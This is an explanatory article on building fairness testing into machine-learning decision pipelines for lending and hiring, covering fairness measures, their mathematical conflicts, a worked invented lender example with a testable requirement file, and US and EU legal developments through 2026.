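# Fairness by design in machine learning: building fairness tests and decision-flow checks into production pipelines

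## What fairness by design means, and the measures it relies on

Fairness by design means building fairness evaluation and correction into the design, development and operation of a machine-learning system, instead of adding them once the system is running. It matters most for systems that make decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, a job interview or a place at a university. A machine-learning model learns to make such decisions from records of earlier ones, and those records often reflect past discrimination. Many countries have laws against discrimination towards protected groups (people who share a characteristic such as sex or race), and these laws also apply to decisions made by software.

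Deleting the protected characteristic from the data mostly fails on its own, because other inputs still carry the information. An address can indicate race, for instance, and a list of hobbies can indicate sex. Inputs that carry information about group membership without naming it are called proxy variables. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) calls the underlying problem "redundant encodings" and rejects the deletion approach, "fairness through unawareness", because of it. Someone therefore has to measure what the system does to each group, and decide when to measure, which part of the system to measure, and what happens if the results are poor.

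A White House report called for "equal opportunity by design" in areas such as credit scoring, as Hardt and colleagues mention. The phrase gained its engineering sense a few years later, when Huang, Nourian and Griest (2021), three researchers at the American credit-scoring company FICO, proposed fairness by design in *Hidden Technical Debts for Fair Machine Learning in Financial Services*. They presented it as a way for lenders to avoid maintenance costs that would otherwise build up unnoticed.

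### The argument from technical debt

A production pipeline is the chain of software that prepares data, trains a model, releases it and runs it on real cases. Huang and colleagues observe that the model is "just a small component" of such a system. Bias can enter almost anywhere else, including how the lender collected its data, the code that fills in missing values, the rules that turn a score into a decision, and the way staff override the result. A fairness check that covers only the model does not examine these other parts.

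In 1992 the programmer Ward Cunningham introduced the metaphor of technical debt, meaning the extra work that an expedient engineering choice creates later. Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) applied the idea to machine learning in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, drawing on their experience at Google. A team may have good reasons to ship quickly and tidy up later, but the tidying grows the longer it is put off, even if nobody knows the debt exists. Engineers normally reduce the debt by refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does), improving tests and deleting unused code. Sculley and colleagues argue that these methods fall short for machine learning, because much of the debt lies in how the parts of the system interact and can't be found by reading any one piece of code. They suggest that a mature system might be at most 5% machine-learning code and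 at least 95% "glue code", which moves data into and out of the machine-learning code.

Two of their mechanisms directly affect fairness, although they were not writing about fairness. One is the principle "Changing Anything Changes Everything". A model mixes its inputs together, so a change to one input can alter the weight it puts on all the others. Suppose an engineer corrects the way a lender's software reads self-employed income. After retraining, the gap in approvals between men and women may change, even though nobody edited any fairness-related code. The other mechanism is the correction cascade, in which a team needs slightly different behaviour from an existing model and trains a small second model to adjust its output. This is quick, but anyone who later wants to improve the original model has to account for the correction, and the same is true of a fairness adjustment added to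 a finished model.

Huang and colleagues looked for debts of this kind across the pipeline and found them in five areas. In the data, the basic problem is that a lender knows whether its borrowers repaid but not whether the applicants it rejected would have. If it rejected more Black applicants in the past, it has fewer outcomes to teach a model about Black borrowers. Proxy variables and missing values add to the problem. Filling each gap with the overall average, for example, can pull a minority group's values towards the majority's. Metrics are another source of debt, because the research literature offers many fairness measures, several of them mathematically incompatible, and replacing one is expensive once a lender has built it into its systems and its dealings with regulators. In monitoring, a typical case is an approval threshold that someone set by hand on old data. As the applicants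 change, the threshold stops producing the balance between groups that it produced at launch.

The next area is mitigation, which the FICO paper calls debiasing. It covers any change to data, training, thresholds or process intended to reduce a measured disparity. Lenders can choose from many algorithms for this but have no agreed guideline for choosing. Some of the algorithms are unstable, and applicants may learn to game them, for instance by hiding their sex to get a more favourable outcome. The last area is integration, which means joining the model to the services before and after it. Testing each part separately doesn't capture their combined effect, and when the joined system produces a biased result, engineers struggle to find which part caused it.

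Huang and colleagues define fairness by design, the proposed remedy, as integrating fairness evaluation and mitigation into a system's whole life cycle, rather than analyzing the model in isolation or adding fairness work onto existing procedure. Its three practices are refactoring code with fairness in mind, designing the components of a decision flow, and writing fairness-specific tests for the production environment. A decision flow is the ordered series of automated and human steps that leads from an application to an outcome for a person. A component is one step of a flow or pipeline, such as a data filter, rule, model or manual review.

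This position paper contains no experiment, and its authors say they are not offering novel solutions. They give no figures for what hidden fairness debt costs a lender or how much of that cost the three practices would save. They also concede that the practices may not apply to some other system-level debts. The argument is plausible and fits what engineers have learned about technical debt in general, but the paper is not evidence that the method works.

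Later work supports this account of the problem more than the proposed solution. *flowengineR* (2025), which presents a framework for building workflows in the programming language R, also holds that no single point in a workflow is enough, since fairness interventions can act at several stages and each needs different information. Practice seems to lag well behind. *A Gray Literature Study on Fairness Requirements in AI-enabled Software Engineering* (2025) surveyed material from outside academic journals and recorded 55 units of text on model training and related mitigation techniques, compared with 9 on fairness testing and evaluation. It concludes that attention to fairness comes mostly during or after model development, and that early design and governance get the least.

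Simply asking for fairness doesn't seem to be enough either. In *Be Fair! Can Machine Learning Engineering Agents Adhere to Fairness Constraints?*, Richter, Stoyanovich and Schelter (2026) asked two AI agents to build machine-learning pipelines that classify melanoma, a skin cancer, fairly across skin tones. The agents' pipelines varied a lot and were consistently worse than manually designed ones in both fairness and predictive quality. This exploratory study of two agents on a medical task shows little about lending directly, but it does show that an instruction to be fair doesn't guarantee a fair pipeline.

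### An invented lender

In this invented example, a lender receives 10,000 loan applications, 8,000 from people in group A and 2,000 from people in group B. Its decision flow has four components. An identity check confirms that applicants are who they say they are. An eligibility rule then removes applicants who don't meet fixed conditions for a loan. A credit model, the only machine-learned component, predicts whether each remaining applicant will repay and approves or declines accordingly. Finally, staff review some cases by hand.

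Disparities can build up from one step to the next, but the measures are easiest to learn on a single component, so this example uses only the credit model. We assume the lender tries it on 1,000 people from each group and knows which of them would repay, though no real lender could know this.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 800 | 600 |
| Would repay, and the model approves | 640 | 480 |
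| Would not repay | 200 | 400 |
| Would not repay, but the model approves | 60 | 120 |
| All approvals | 700 | 600 |

Four rates follow from these counts, and nearly every group measure of fairness compares one or more of them.

| Rate | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | approvals ÷ everyone | 700/1,000 = 70% | 600/1,000 = 60% |
| True positive rate | approved repayers ÷ all repayers | 640/800 = 80% | 480/600 = 80% |
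| False positive rate | approved non-repayers ÷ all non-repayers | 60/200 = 30% | 120/400 = 30% |
| Positive predictive value | approved repayers ÷ all approvals | 640/700 = 91% | 480/600 = 80% |

Here, "positive" means repaying, or a prediction of repaying. Much published work on credit and crime treats the bad outcome as positive, which swaps the meanings of false positive and false negative. Two teams using different conventions can easily compare the wrong numbers.

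### What each group measure compares

Demographic parity holds when selection rates are equal across groups. The demographic parity difference is the gap between the highest and lowest group selection rates, which is 10 percentage points for this model. The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the reference group. With A as the reference, it is 60/70, or 0.86. The four-fifths rule in US employment law uses this ratio. Demographic parity can be measured without knowing who repaid, and for that reason *Fairness*, a textbook chapter from Carnegie Mellon University, calls it straightforward to monitor in production.

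Ignoring repayment is also the main weakness of demographic parity. Hardt and colleagues point out that a lender could satisfy the measure by approving qualified people in one group and unqualified people in the other, as long as the approval rates matched. They also object that a perfect model can fail it. In the example, a model that approved exactly the people who would repay would have selection rates of 80% and 60%. The demographic parity difference would be 20 percentage points, twice that of the flawed model in the table.

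Whether that objection is decisive depends on how much one trusts the outcome the model predicts. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics*, the user guide to a software library that computes these measures, says demographic parity may be suitable when the data misrepresent the world, or when they represent it accurately but the world itself is unjust. If people in group B repay less often because earlier lenders charged them predatory rates, then "would repay" partly reflects that treatment, and even a model that predicts it perfectly will perpetuate the treatment's effects. If the data are accurate and the world they describe is just, demographic parity may not measure anything useful.

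Equalized odds, which Hardt and colleagues introduced, treats the recorded outcomes as correct. It requires every group to have the same chance of approval among people who would repay (the true positive rate) and among people who would not (the false positive rate). The equalized odds difference is the larger of the gaps between groups in these two rates, and it is zero for this model. A looser version, equal opportunity, compares only the true positive rates, on the reasoning that people who would repay a loan deserve an equal chance of getting one. A perfect model always satisfies both. Both measures require known outcomes, but a lender never learns which of the applicants it declined would have repaid.

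Predictive parity compares positive predictive values across groups. The model fails this test because 9% of approved borrowers in group A default, compared with 20% in group B. A loan officer who notices this has some reason to distrust approvals for group B, which can lead to unequal treatment later in the decision flow.

The related property for scores is calibration within groups, which means, for example, that 70% of the people in each group who receive a score of 0.7 repay. Calibrated scores don't guarantee predictive parity. Suppose that everyone above the approval threshold scores either 0.95 or 0.75, and that the higher score goes to half of the approved people in group A but only a quarter of those in group B. Then 85% of approved people in A repay and 80% in B, although every score means the same thing in both groups. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) shows that applying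 a threshold can break parity even when the scores are true probabilities, and gives an algorithm that restores it by adjusting the decisions afterwards, using some randomness and each person's group membership.

### Why the measures cannot all be equal

So the credit model is fair by equalized odds but unfair by demographic parity and predictive parity. This conflict comes from the difference in repayment rates, 80% against 60%, and better engineering would not remove it.

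Start with the selection rate. If p is the share of a group that would repay, then

selection rate = p × true positive rate + (1 − p) × false positive rate.

When the two groups have the same true and false positive rates, the gap in selection rates is the difference in p multiplied by the difference between the true and false positive rates. For the lender, 0.2 × 0.5 gives the 10-point gap. The gap disappears only if the groups repay equally often, or if the model approves repayers and non-repayers at the same rate, in which case it is useless for predicting repayment.

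The conflict with predictive parity became famous through criminal justice. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, was biased against Black defendants. Those who did not go on to reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to receive a high-risk rating. The tool's developer, Northpointe, replied that COMPAS satisfied predictive parity. Both were right about the numbers. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that they had to be, given that 51% of the Black defendants in the data reoffended and 39% of the white ones. The proof is a single identity, which carries over to lending if p is again the share who would repay, FPR the false positive rate, FNR the false negative rate (one minus the true positive rate) and PPV the positive predictive value:

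FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

For group A the right-hand side is 4 × 0.094 × 0.8, and for group B it is 1.5 × 0.25 × 0.8. Both come to 30%. Suppose the lender insists that approved people in B repay as often as those in A, 91% of the time, while the true positive rate stays at 80%. Under the identity, B's false positive rate must then fall to about 11%, so the model can approve only 45 of the 400 non-repayers instead of 120. The model no longer satisfies equalized odds, and it also moves further from demographic parity because B's selection rate drops from 60% to 52.5%. If B's false positive rate stays at 30%, the lender can't reach 91% repayment in B. Even if the model approved all 600 repayers along with the 120 non-repayers, only 83% of those approved would repay.

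Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved the corresponding result for scores. In lending terms, their three conditions are calibration within groups, the same average score in both groups for people who would repay, and the same for people who would not. All three can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates (p above).

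The lender's figures illustrate the core of the proof. Suppose that, in both groups, repayers have an average score of y and non-repayers an average score of x. Calibration makes the total of all scores in a group equal to the number of people in it who repay, so 800y + 200x = 800 in group A and 600y + 400x = 600 in group B. The only solution is y = 1 and x = 0, which means the model predicts every outcome correctly and with certainty. With equal base rates, the two equations would be the same and many solutions would exist.

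The two theorems have different conditions, although people often treat them as the same. Kleinberg and colleagues' result also covers yes-or-no decisions, where calibration means that approved people repay at the same rate in both groups and that declined people would have too. Chouldechova's predictive parity concerns only the people the model flags, which for a lender means those it approves, so slightly more models can combine it with equal error rates when repayment rates differ. For example, a model that approves half the repayers in each group and no non-repayers has equal error rates, and everyone it approves repays. It satisfies predictive parity but not calibration, because 400 of the 600 people declined in A would have repaid, compared with 300 of the 700 in B. For any model that approves some repayers and some non-repayers, as every lender's does in practice, error rates and positive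 predictive values can both be equal across groups only if repayment rates are equal too.

Relaxing the requirement that error rates be equal across groups helps only a little. According to *Algorithmic Fairness with Monotone Likelihood Ratios*, Pleiss and colleagues showed in 2017 that calibration is compatible with equalising one error rate, but that doing so essentially requires randomising some of an existing model's predictions. This would be hard to explain to an applicant who was rejected as a result. Human judgement faces the same limits, because Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem holds for any way of assigning scores, including a panel of loan officers.

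How badly the measures conflict depends on how far apart the groups' repayment rates are, so a lender can't use the conflict to excuse every disparity. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version of their result, in which nearly meeting all three conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. The conflict can be small when base rates are nearly equal. If 78% of group B would repay instead of 60%, the same true and false positive rates would leave the groups one point apart in selection rate and about one point apart in positive predictive value. A lender can estimate the difference in repayment rates before invoking the theorem.

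### Individual and counterfactual fairness

Group measures are averages, so a model can satisfy them while treating particular people arbitrarily. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) proposes individual fairness, which requires that similar people receive similar decisions. The difference between two applicants' chances of approval may be no larger than the distance between the applicants on a scale of similarity made for the task. Dwork and colleagues count obtaining that scale among the most challenging aspects of their framework, and suggest that a regulator or a civil rights organisation might supply it.

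*Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) defines a decision as fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. To test this, a lender needs a causal model of how group membership affects the rest of an application, because someone of another race might also have had a different address, schooling and credit history. Huang and colleagues consider this analysis valuable for finding the root cause of discrimination, but expect it to be difficult in real systems, where the causal relationships can keep changing. The group measures need only counts of decisions by group, plus outcomes for every measure except selection rates.

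## Writing a fairness requirement that can be tested

A lender has to choose one fairness measure for a particular decision and set a numerical limit on it. A fairness requirement records these choices in a form that can be tested, naming the groups, the decision, the measure, the limit and the person responsible. Without one, an engineer who finds a 10-point gap in approval rates between groups can't tell whether to stop the release.

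*Towards Systematic Specification and Verification of Fairness Requirements* (Ramadan, Ruohonen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a requirement that nobody could check, which is that loan-approval software must treat all applicants fairly, regardless of financial background. Fair treatment could refer to approval rates, false positives or something else. "Financial background" could include income and employment history, so a lender that followed the requirement literally could not assess credit.

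A fairness requirement should specify whom it protects, which characteristics should not affect how those people are treated, which notion of fairness applies, and which inputs the organisation can justify using even if they disadvantage a group. The justified inputs are easy to forget, and the requirement has to state where in the decision flow each one is permitted. In one banking example, an identity check may lawfully use nationality and place of birth to look for money laundering, but its risk score then passes to a credit model, where the same information can bias the decision. An automated test also needs a limit and a dataset, and somebody must have the authority to grant exceptions.

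### Choosing the decision, the measure and the groups

For the invented lender, "approval" could mean the credit model's output or the offer an applicant receives after manual review. Applicants can borrow only if they receive an offer, so the main requirement should cover offers, even if the lender also sets requirements for individual components.

The choice of measure depends on which harm the lender most wants to prevent, and on which outcomes it can observe.

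| Harm to prevent | Measure | Data needed besides group labels |
|---|---|---|
| Past discrimination keeps a group out of credit | Impact ratio or demographic parity difference | Decisions for all applicants |
| People who would repay are refused more often in one group | Difference in true positive rates | Repayment, including by declined applicants |
| Borrowers in one group default more often on the loans they get | Difference in positive predictive values | Repayment by approved borrowers only |

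Other decisions involve other harms. Amsterdam, for example, wanted a welfare-fraud model to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly across groups.

The lender also has to decide which combinations of characteristics to check, because equal averages can hide large gaps. Suppose group A has four times as many applicants as group B, and half the applicants in each group are women. If the selection rate is 55% for men and 45% for women in group A, and 30% for men and 70% for women in group B, then it is 50% for each group and for each sex overall. Separate tests on group and sex would show no difference.

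Checking every combination of characteristics soon leaves too few people in each subgroup. Dividing the 2,000 applicants in group B by sex and five age bands gives about 200 per subgroup, and at that size chance alone can move a 50% selection rate by about 7 points either way. The requirement needs a minimum group size, and the lender should check smaller groups in other ways, such as reading individual files.

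### One requirement written out

This is a complete requirement for the invented lender, in a form that a program can read. All its figures are invented.

```yaml
id: FAIR-01
decision: loan offered to the applicant, after manual review
harm: past refusals continue to keep some groups out of credit
groups:
  compare: [group, sex, group x sex]
  minimum_size: 200
  reference: highest selection rate
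measure: impact ratio
limits:
  block_release_below: 0.80
  require_review_below: 0.90
inputs:
  never_in_credit_model: [group, sex, nationality]
  justified: [income, existing_debt, payment_history]
alternatives:
  candidates: 20
  max_extra_default_rate: 0.002
  choose: highest impact ratio
data: latest 10,000 complete applications, rerun through the new version
owner: head of lending
exceptions:
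  granted_by: fair-lending officer
  needs: written reason
  expire_after_days: 90
```

Suppose a new version of the flow would offer loans to 4,000 of the 8,000 applicants in group A and 840 of the 2,000 in group B. The selection rates are 50% and 42%, and the impact ratio is 0.84. The release isn't blocked, but somebody has to review it.

The owner and the person who grants exceptions are different people because the head of lending wants the new version to go live and shouldn't be able to waive the test that is holding it up. Exceptions expire so that a temporary waiver nobody revisits doesn't permanently replace the original limit.

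Rerunning old applications is simple for the automated steps but not for the manual review. If the new version sends different cases to staff, they have to decide those cases afresh, preferably without seeing the earlier result.

### How fair is fair enough

The file contains both hard constraints and a tolerated range. The ban on using nationality in the credit model works as a hard constraint because the model either reads that field or doesn't. A hard constraint on outcomes, such as exactly equal selection rates, would fail almost every time. Even if the lender's decision flow treated both groups identically and approved half of each in the long run, the rates among 8,000 and 2,000 applicants would differ by more than about 2.5 points one time in twenty. A range allows for this variation, but people will disagree about where to set its limits.

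Most teams borrow their threshold of 0.80 from the four-fifths rule, which US federal agencies published in 1978 in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. If one group's selection rate was below four-fifths of the highest group's, the agencies would generally regard that as evidence of adverse impact. They used the rule as a rough guide to which employers to look at more closely. Under the guidelines, smaller differences can count if they are statistically and practically significant, and larger ones may not if the numbers are small. A ratio of 0.81 therefore did not rule out a finding of adverse impact, and the rule was not written for lending.

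Limits of 0.1 or 0.05 on the demographic parity difference have even less authority, because they are conventions among researchers and toolkit developers. IBM's AI Fairness 360 toolkit, for instance, has presented values between −0.1 and 0.1 as fair.

A limit on the ratio of selection rates and a limit on their difference can also give different results. The four-fifths rule allows a gap of one fifth of the reference group's selection rate, so it matches a difference limit of 0.1 only when that rate is 50%, and a limit of 0.05 only when it is 25%.

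| Selection rates | Difference | Within 0.1? | Impact ratio | At least 0.80? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% and 80% | 0.15 | No | 0.84 | Yes |
| 70% and 60% | 0.10 | Just | 0.86 | Yes |
| 5% and 3% | 0.02 | Yes | 0.60 | No |

The 70% and 60% in the middle row are the credit model's rates from the earlier example. The model passes if the limit is "at most 0.1" and should fail if the limit is "below 0.1". But many programming languages calculate 0.7 minus 0.6 as very slightly less than 0.1, so it would pass the second test too. More seriously, the top row's selection rates of 95% and 80% satisfy the four-fifths rule, even though applicants in the second group are four times as likely to be refused (20% against 5%). A lender with high approval rates should also compare refusal rates.

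No fixed number really settles how fair is fair enough, since an avoidable gap of 5 points may be worse than an unavoidable gap of 10. Disparate impact law, under which a neutral practice can be unlawful because of its effects, deals with this better. US credit rules contained such a test until July 2026. *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the US regulator for consumer lending, explains that a practice that fell disproportionately on a protected group could be unlawful without any intent to discriminate. The lender could defend the practice by showing that it served a legitimate business need that could not reasonably be met as well by less disparate means.

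The "alternatives" entry in the file turns that idea into a test a program can run. The lender trains 20 candidate models, rejects any whose expected default rate is more than 0.2 percentage points above the lowest, and chooses the remaining model with the highest impact ratio. If one candidate has a ratio of 0.84 and another has 0.91 with 0.1 points more defaults, both clear the four-fifths rule, but the lender has to choose the second. The 0.2-point limit reflects a judgement about how much money the lender will give up for a smaller gap, and its managers should make that judgement openly instead of leaving it to whoever tunes the model.

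### Generating the tests from the requirement

Someone still has to translate a file like this into code, and the two can become inconsistent over time. Ramadan and colleagues propose automating this translation. An engineer would fill in a sentence template with help from a knowledge graph (a database of linked concepts) that covers protected characteristics, their proxies, the relevant laws and known threats to fairness. Software would compile the result into machine-readable rules, attach them to the system's design diagrams, and then add them to the program as code annotations or configuration checks, which a tool can verify without running the program. The software would also generate test cases from the design, to run automatically whenever someone changes the code.

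One example is a loan system that sends applicants with an income above 5,000 to one model and everyone else to another. If income is a proxy for age, the design check would flag the split before anyone trained either model.

In September 2025 the framework was only a plan, but parts of the idea already existed elsewhere. Albarghouthi and Vinitsky showed in 2019 how programmers can attach fairness conditions to Python functions and have them checked as the program runs. MBFair, a tool by Ramadan and others, verifies software designs, but only for individual fairness in if-then-else programs.

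Even if someone built the whole framework, they would still need other tests. The design checks treat the machine-learning model as a black box and make no assumptions about its output, so they can't find a disparity that arises inside it. The generated tests are supposed to confirm that protected characteristics and their proxies don't influence decisions. Income influences every sensible lending decision and is also a proxy for several protected characteristics, so these tests would reject nearly any credit model unless the requirement lists the inputs the lender can justify.

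### The change in US credit law

Lenders in the United States used to have a clear federal reason to run such tests. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) prohibits discrimination in lending, and Regulation B, which implements it, had recognised disparate impact since 1977. The CFPB removed that recognition in its final rule of April 2026, and since 21 July 2026 Regulation B has stated that the Act does not cover disparate impact. Neutral criteria are now unlawful only if they work as proxies that someone designed or applied intending to advantage or disadvantage people because of a protected characteristic.

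The CFPB's case rests mainly on ECOA's wording. The Supreme Court has accepted disparate impact claims under employment and housing laws that contain phrases about effects, such as "otherwise adversely affect" and "otherwise make unavailable". ECOA has no such phrase and bars discrimination "on the basis of" race, sex and other characteristics. The original rule-makers relied on congressional committee reports, which the CFPB considers too weak to outweigh the text.

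Opponents answer that a 1976 Senate report expressly left courts free to consider the effects of a lender's practices. They also point out that ECOA makes intent a factor in setting punitive damages, which would be odd if every violation were intentional. The CFPB replies that the provision may distinguish degrees of intent. The hardest precedent for the CFPB is the Supreme Court's decision that a section of the Fair Housing Act covers effects even though its text doesn't mention them. The CFPB attributes that reading to neighbouring provisions that ECOA lacks.

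Courts have not settled the matter. Two of the four plaintiffs in the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), BLDS and SolasAI, sell fair-lending analysis and so have a commercial interest in the outcome. The plaintiffs did not ask the judge to suspend the rule during the case, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a law-firm blog, and written arguments will continue until 12 January 2027. According to the blog, an appeal is likely and the Supreme Court may well side with the CFPB. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development association filed a second suit on 29 October 2026, as Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* for the National Consumer Law Center, which represents them.

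### The argument over outcome testing

The dispute about wording stems from a disagreement over whether outcomes are the right thing to examine. Supporters of outcome testing argued in comments to the CFPB that intent is hard to prove, especially when an automated model makes the decision. A model trained on old records has no motive for a court to uncover. The engineers who built it may not have known that one of its inputs hurts a particular group, and if the law prohibits only intentional discrimination, they have little reason to find out.

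Opponents of disparate impact point out that groups differ in ways that matter to lenders. In the invented example, even a perfect model would approve 80% of one group and 60% of the other. They say a lender that has to explain every such gap is "guilty of discrimination until proved innocent", a phrase the CFPB quotes from Justice Clarence Thomas. They also argue that fear of lawsuits pushes lenders to adjust decisions by race or sex until approval rates match, which would itself be discrimination and perhaps unconstitutional. Finally, they expect lenders to avoid new methods that might widen access to credit, because nobody can be sure how those methods will affect each group.

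The first argument is weaker than it sounds against the old test, because a gap alone never made a practice unlawful. A lender could defend the practice by showing a business need and the lack of a better alternative. The worry about balancing is more serious, but it applies to some remedies more than others. Setting separate approval thresholds by race is legally risky, whereas measuring a gap, or dropping an input that adds little to prediction, treats no applicant differently because of race. Opponents of the rule also told the CFPB that its proposal gave no examples of lenders balancing their numbers. On the third argument, each side can say its approach expands credit, and the CFPB answered mostly with commenters' opinions and its own concern rather than measurements.

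### Duties that remain for lenders

The Fair Housing Act still covers disparate impact, as the Supreme Court held in 2015. It applies to home loans, so it matters to mortgage lenders but rarely to a company that makes only student or personal loans.

State law goes further. New Jersey's Division on Civil Rights adopted disparate-impact rules in December 2025 under the state's anti-discrimination law, which covers lending. California's Fair Employment and Housing Act covers discriminatory effects in home finance.

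In July 2025 the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office announced a settlement with Earnest Operations, a student-loan company, in *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025). In the settlement document, *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the office alleged that Earnest had never tested its models for disparate impact. It said one model used the average default rate at an applicant's college or university, which penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. It also said an automatic rule rejected anyone without at least a green card before assessing their creditworthiness. Earnest's own policy required its compliance officer to receive written certification for each new lending criterion, but the office alleged that the officer never received any. Earnest denied the allegations.

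Under the settlement, Earnest has to test its lending models every year, and again after events such as a model update or a credible complaint from an employee. It also has to keep an inventory of the models with their training data, parameters, dates of use and test results. These terms come close to making fairness by design a legal obligation, although the clause on annual testing does not specify a fairness measure or a limit.

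The office alleged that Earnest's use of the college default rate breached ECOA and, separately, that it was an unfair practice under the state's consumer protection law. The new federal Regulation B would make the ECOA claim harder to bring, because the office alleged a disparate effect and did not need to show that anyone at Earnest meant to harm Black applicants. The state-law claim does not depend on Regulation B.

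A nationwide lender therefore still has good reason to test. Industry groups asked the CFPB to confirm that lenders may keep estimating their applicants' demographic make-up for this purpose, but the agency declined to give guidance, partly because it has no authority over the other laws involved.

Federal and state officials can also put opposing pressure on a lender. *Attorney General Bonta Supports Fair Lending Programs and Practices* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) reports that California and other states wrote to Wells Fargo in November 2026 to oppose a federal investigation of the bank's programmes for expanding homeownership among households of color.

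### Hiring, and the European Union

In hiring, disparate impact has a firmer basis. The Supreme Court recognised it under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law on employment discrimination, in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), and Congress later wrote it into the statute. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop relying on disparate impact as far as possible, but an executive order can't repeal a statute, so workers can still sue.

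The best-known discrimination suit over hiring software is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley says that employers using Workday's screening tools rejected him for more than 100 jobs, and he alleges discrimination by race, age and disability. In 2024 a federal judge in California allowed claims to proceed on the theory that Workday, a software vendor, acted as an agent of the employers. In May 2025 the judge let the age claim go forward as a collective action, which other applicants aged 40 and over could join. The court has not found that the tools discriminate, but its rulings give vendors, as well as the employers who use their software, reason to test for discrimination.

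Under New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, an employer may use an automated tool to screen candidates only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, and the employer publishes a summary. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply, but anyone suing under Title VII could use that ratio as evidence.

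The European Union's AI Act classes most systems that assess people's creditworthiness or screen job applicants as high-risk. Their providers will have to examine training, validation and testing data for biases that could lead to prohibited discrimination, and take suitable measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. The National Law Review reported in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026) that an amendment had postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for credit and hiring systems, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

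Lenders and employers still can't ignore outcomes during the delay, because older EU laws prohibit indirect discrimination, the European counterpart of disparate impact, on grounds including sex and ethnic origin. Data protection law restricts collecting some of the group data that a test would need. The AI Act leaves the provider to choose the measure and limit, so a European lender has to write its own requirement too.

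## Obtaining the group labels that tests need

Testing FAIR-01 means comparing loan offers by group and by sex, which requires a group label for each applicant. Many organisations don't have these labels, and Huang and colleagues point out that demographic parity and equalized odds are hard to measure in production without them. US health insurers lack race data for most of their members, partly because people fear what an insurer might do with it. In US consumer lending, the main obstacle is that the law usually forbids lenders to ask for such data.

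### What US lenders may ask

Regulation B bars a lender from asking about an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex (CFPB, *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information*). Age is not on the list, so a lender can usually test by age with the dates of birth it already holds.

Mortgages are the largest exception. Lenders have to request race, ethnicity and sex for most home loans, and many small-business lenders have to request them for a firm's main owners. But mortgage applicants can decline to answer, and *STRATA* (2025), which presents a model for estimating race, notes that a substantial share of mortgage records don't include race.

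For car loans, credit cards and other consumer credit, a lender can ask applicants about group membership only as part of a "self-test", an exception that dates from the Federal Reserve's *Equal Credit Opportunity* (2003). The lender must tell applicants that they don't have to answer, that it is asking to monitor its compliance with ECOA, and that it may not discriminate based on their answer or refusal to answer. If it plans to fill in missing answers from an applicant's appearance or surname, it must disclose that too.

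The CFPB's *§ 1002.15 Incentives for self-testing and self-correction* defines a self-test as a study that is designed and used specifically to check compliance with ECOA and that produces information that can't be obtained from loan files. If the lender corrects any likely violation, the results are privileged, so agencies and applicants can't obtain them for an ECOA case. A survey of applicants can qualify, but a statistical analysis of existing loan files does not. Most release tests rerun old applications, so a lender should assume that a regulator or plaintiff could obtain the results. Even a qualifying self-test isn't privileged in a case brought only under state law, and many disparate impact claims will now have to be brought that way.

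Judging by the three changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the April 2026 rule that removed disparate impact from Regulation B did not change the limits on asking for group labels. But it may have narrowed the self-test exception. The CFPB reads ECOA as not covering unintended disparities, so a survey meant only to measure gaps in outcomes might not count as a self-test, and the lender would then have had no permission to ask. Designing the survey to also look for intentional discrimination, such as staff treating similar applicants differently, would reduce that risk.

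### European rules on sensitive data

EU data protection law treats racial or ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation as special categories of data, which an organisation may process only on limited grounds such as explicit consent. Sex and age are not special categories. Estimated ethnicity is restricted too, because the EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that data indirectly revealing a sensitive characteristic has the same protection.

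Article 10(5) of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, allowed providers of high-risk systems to process special-category data where this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do. Providers had to pseudonymise the data, restrict and document access to it, keep it from other parties, and delete it once they had corrected the bias or the retention period ended.

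In its Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the permission to other AI systems and to organisations that use AI supplied by someone else. Guidance written for the 2024 text may be out of date, so a European lender should check the exact conditions in the Act as amended in July 2026.

### Asking, linking and test panels

Where the law allows it, asking people directly gives the most accurate label for each person who answers, but the people who answer may not be typical. For example, the invented lender's proposed new version would offer loans to 50% of group A and 42% of group B (840 of 2,000 applicants). If the lender asks after announcing its decisions, and in group B 70% of successful applicants answer but only 50% of the 1,160 it refused, it will have 588 successful and 580 unsuccessful respondents, an apparent selection rate of 50%. If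 response in group A doesn't depend on the decision, the 8-point gap disappears from the data. Asking on the application form, before anyone knows the outcome, removes this particular distortion.

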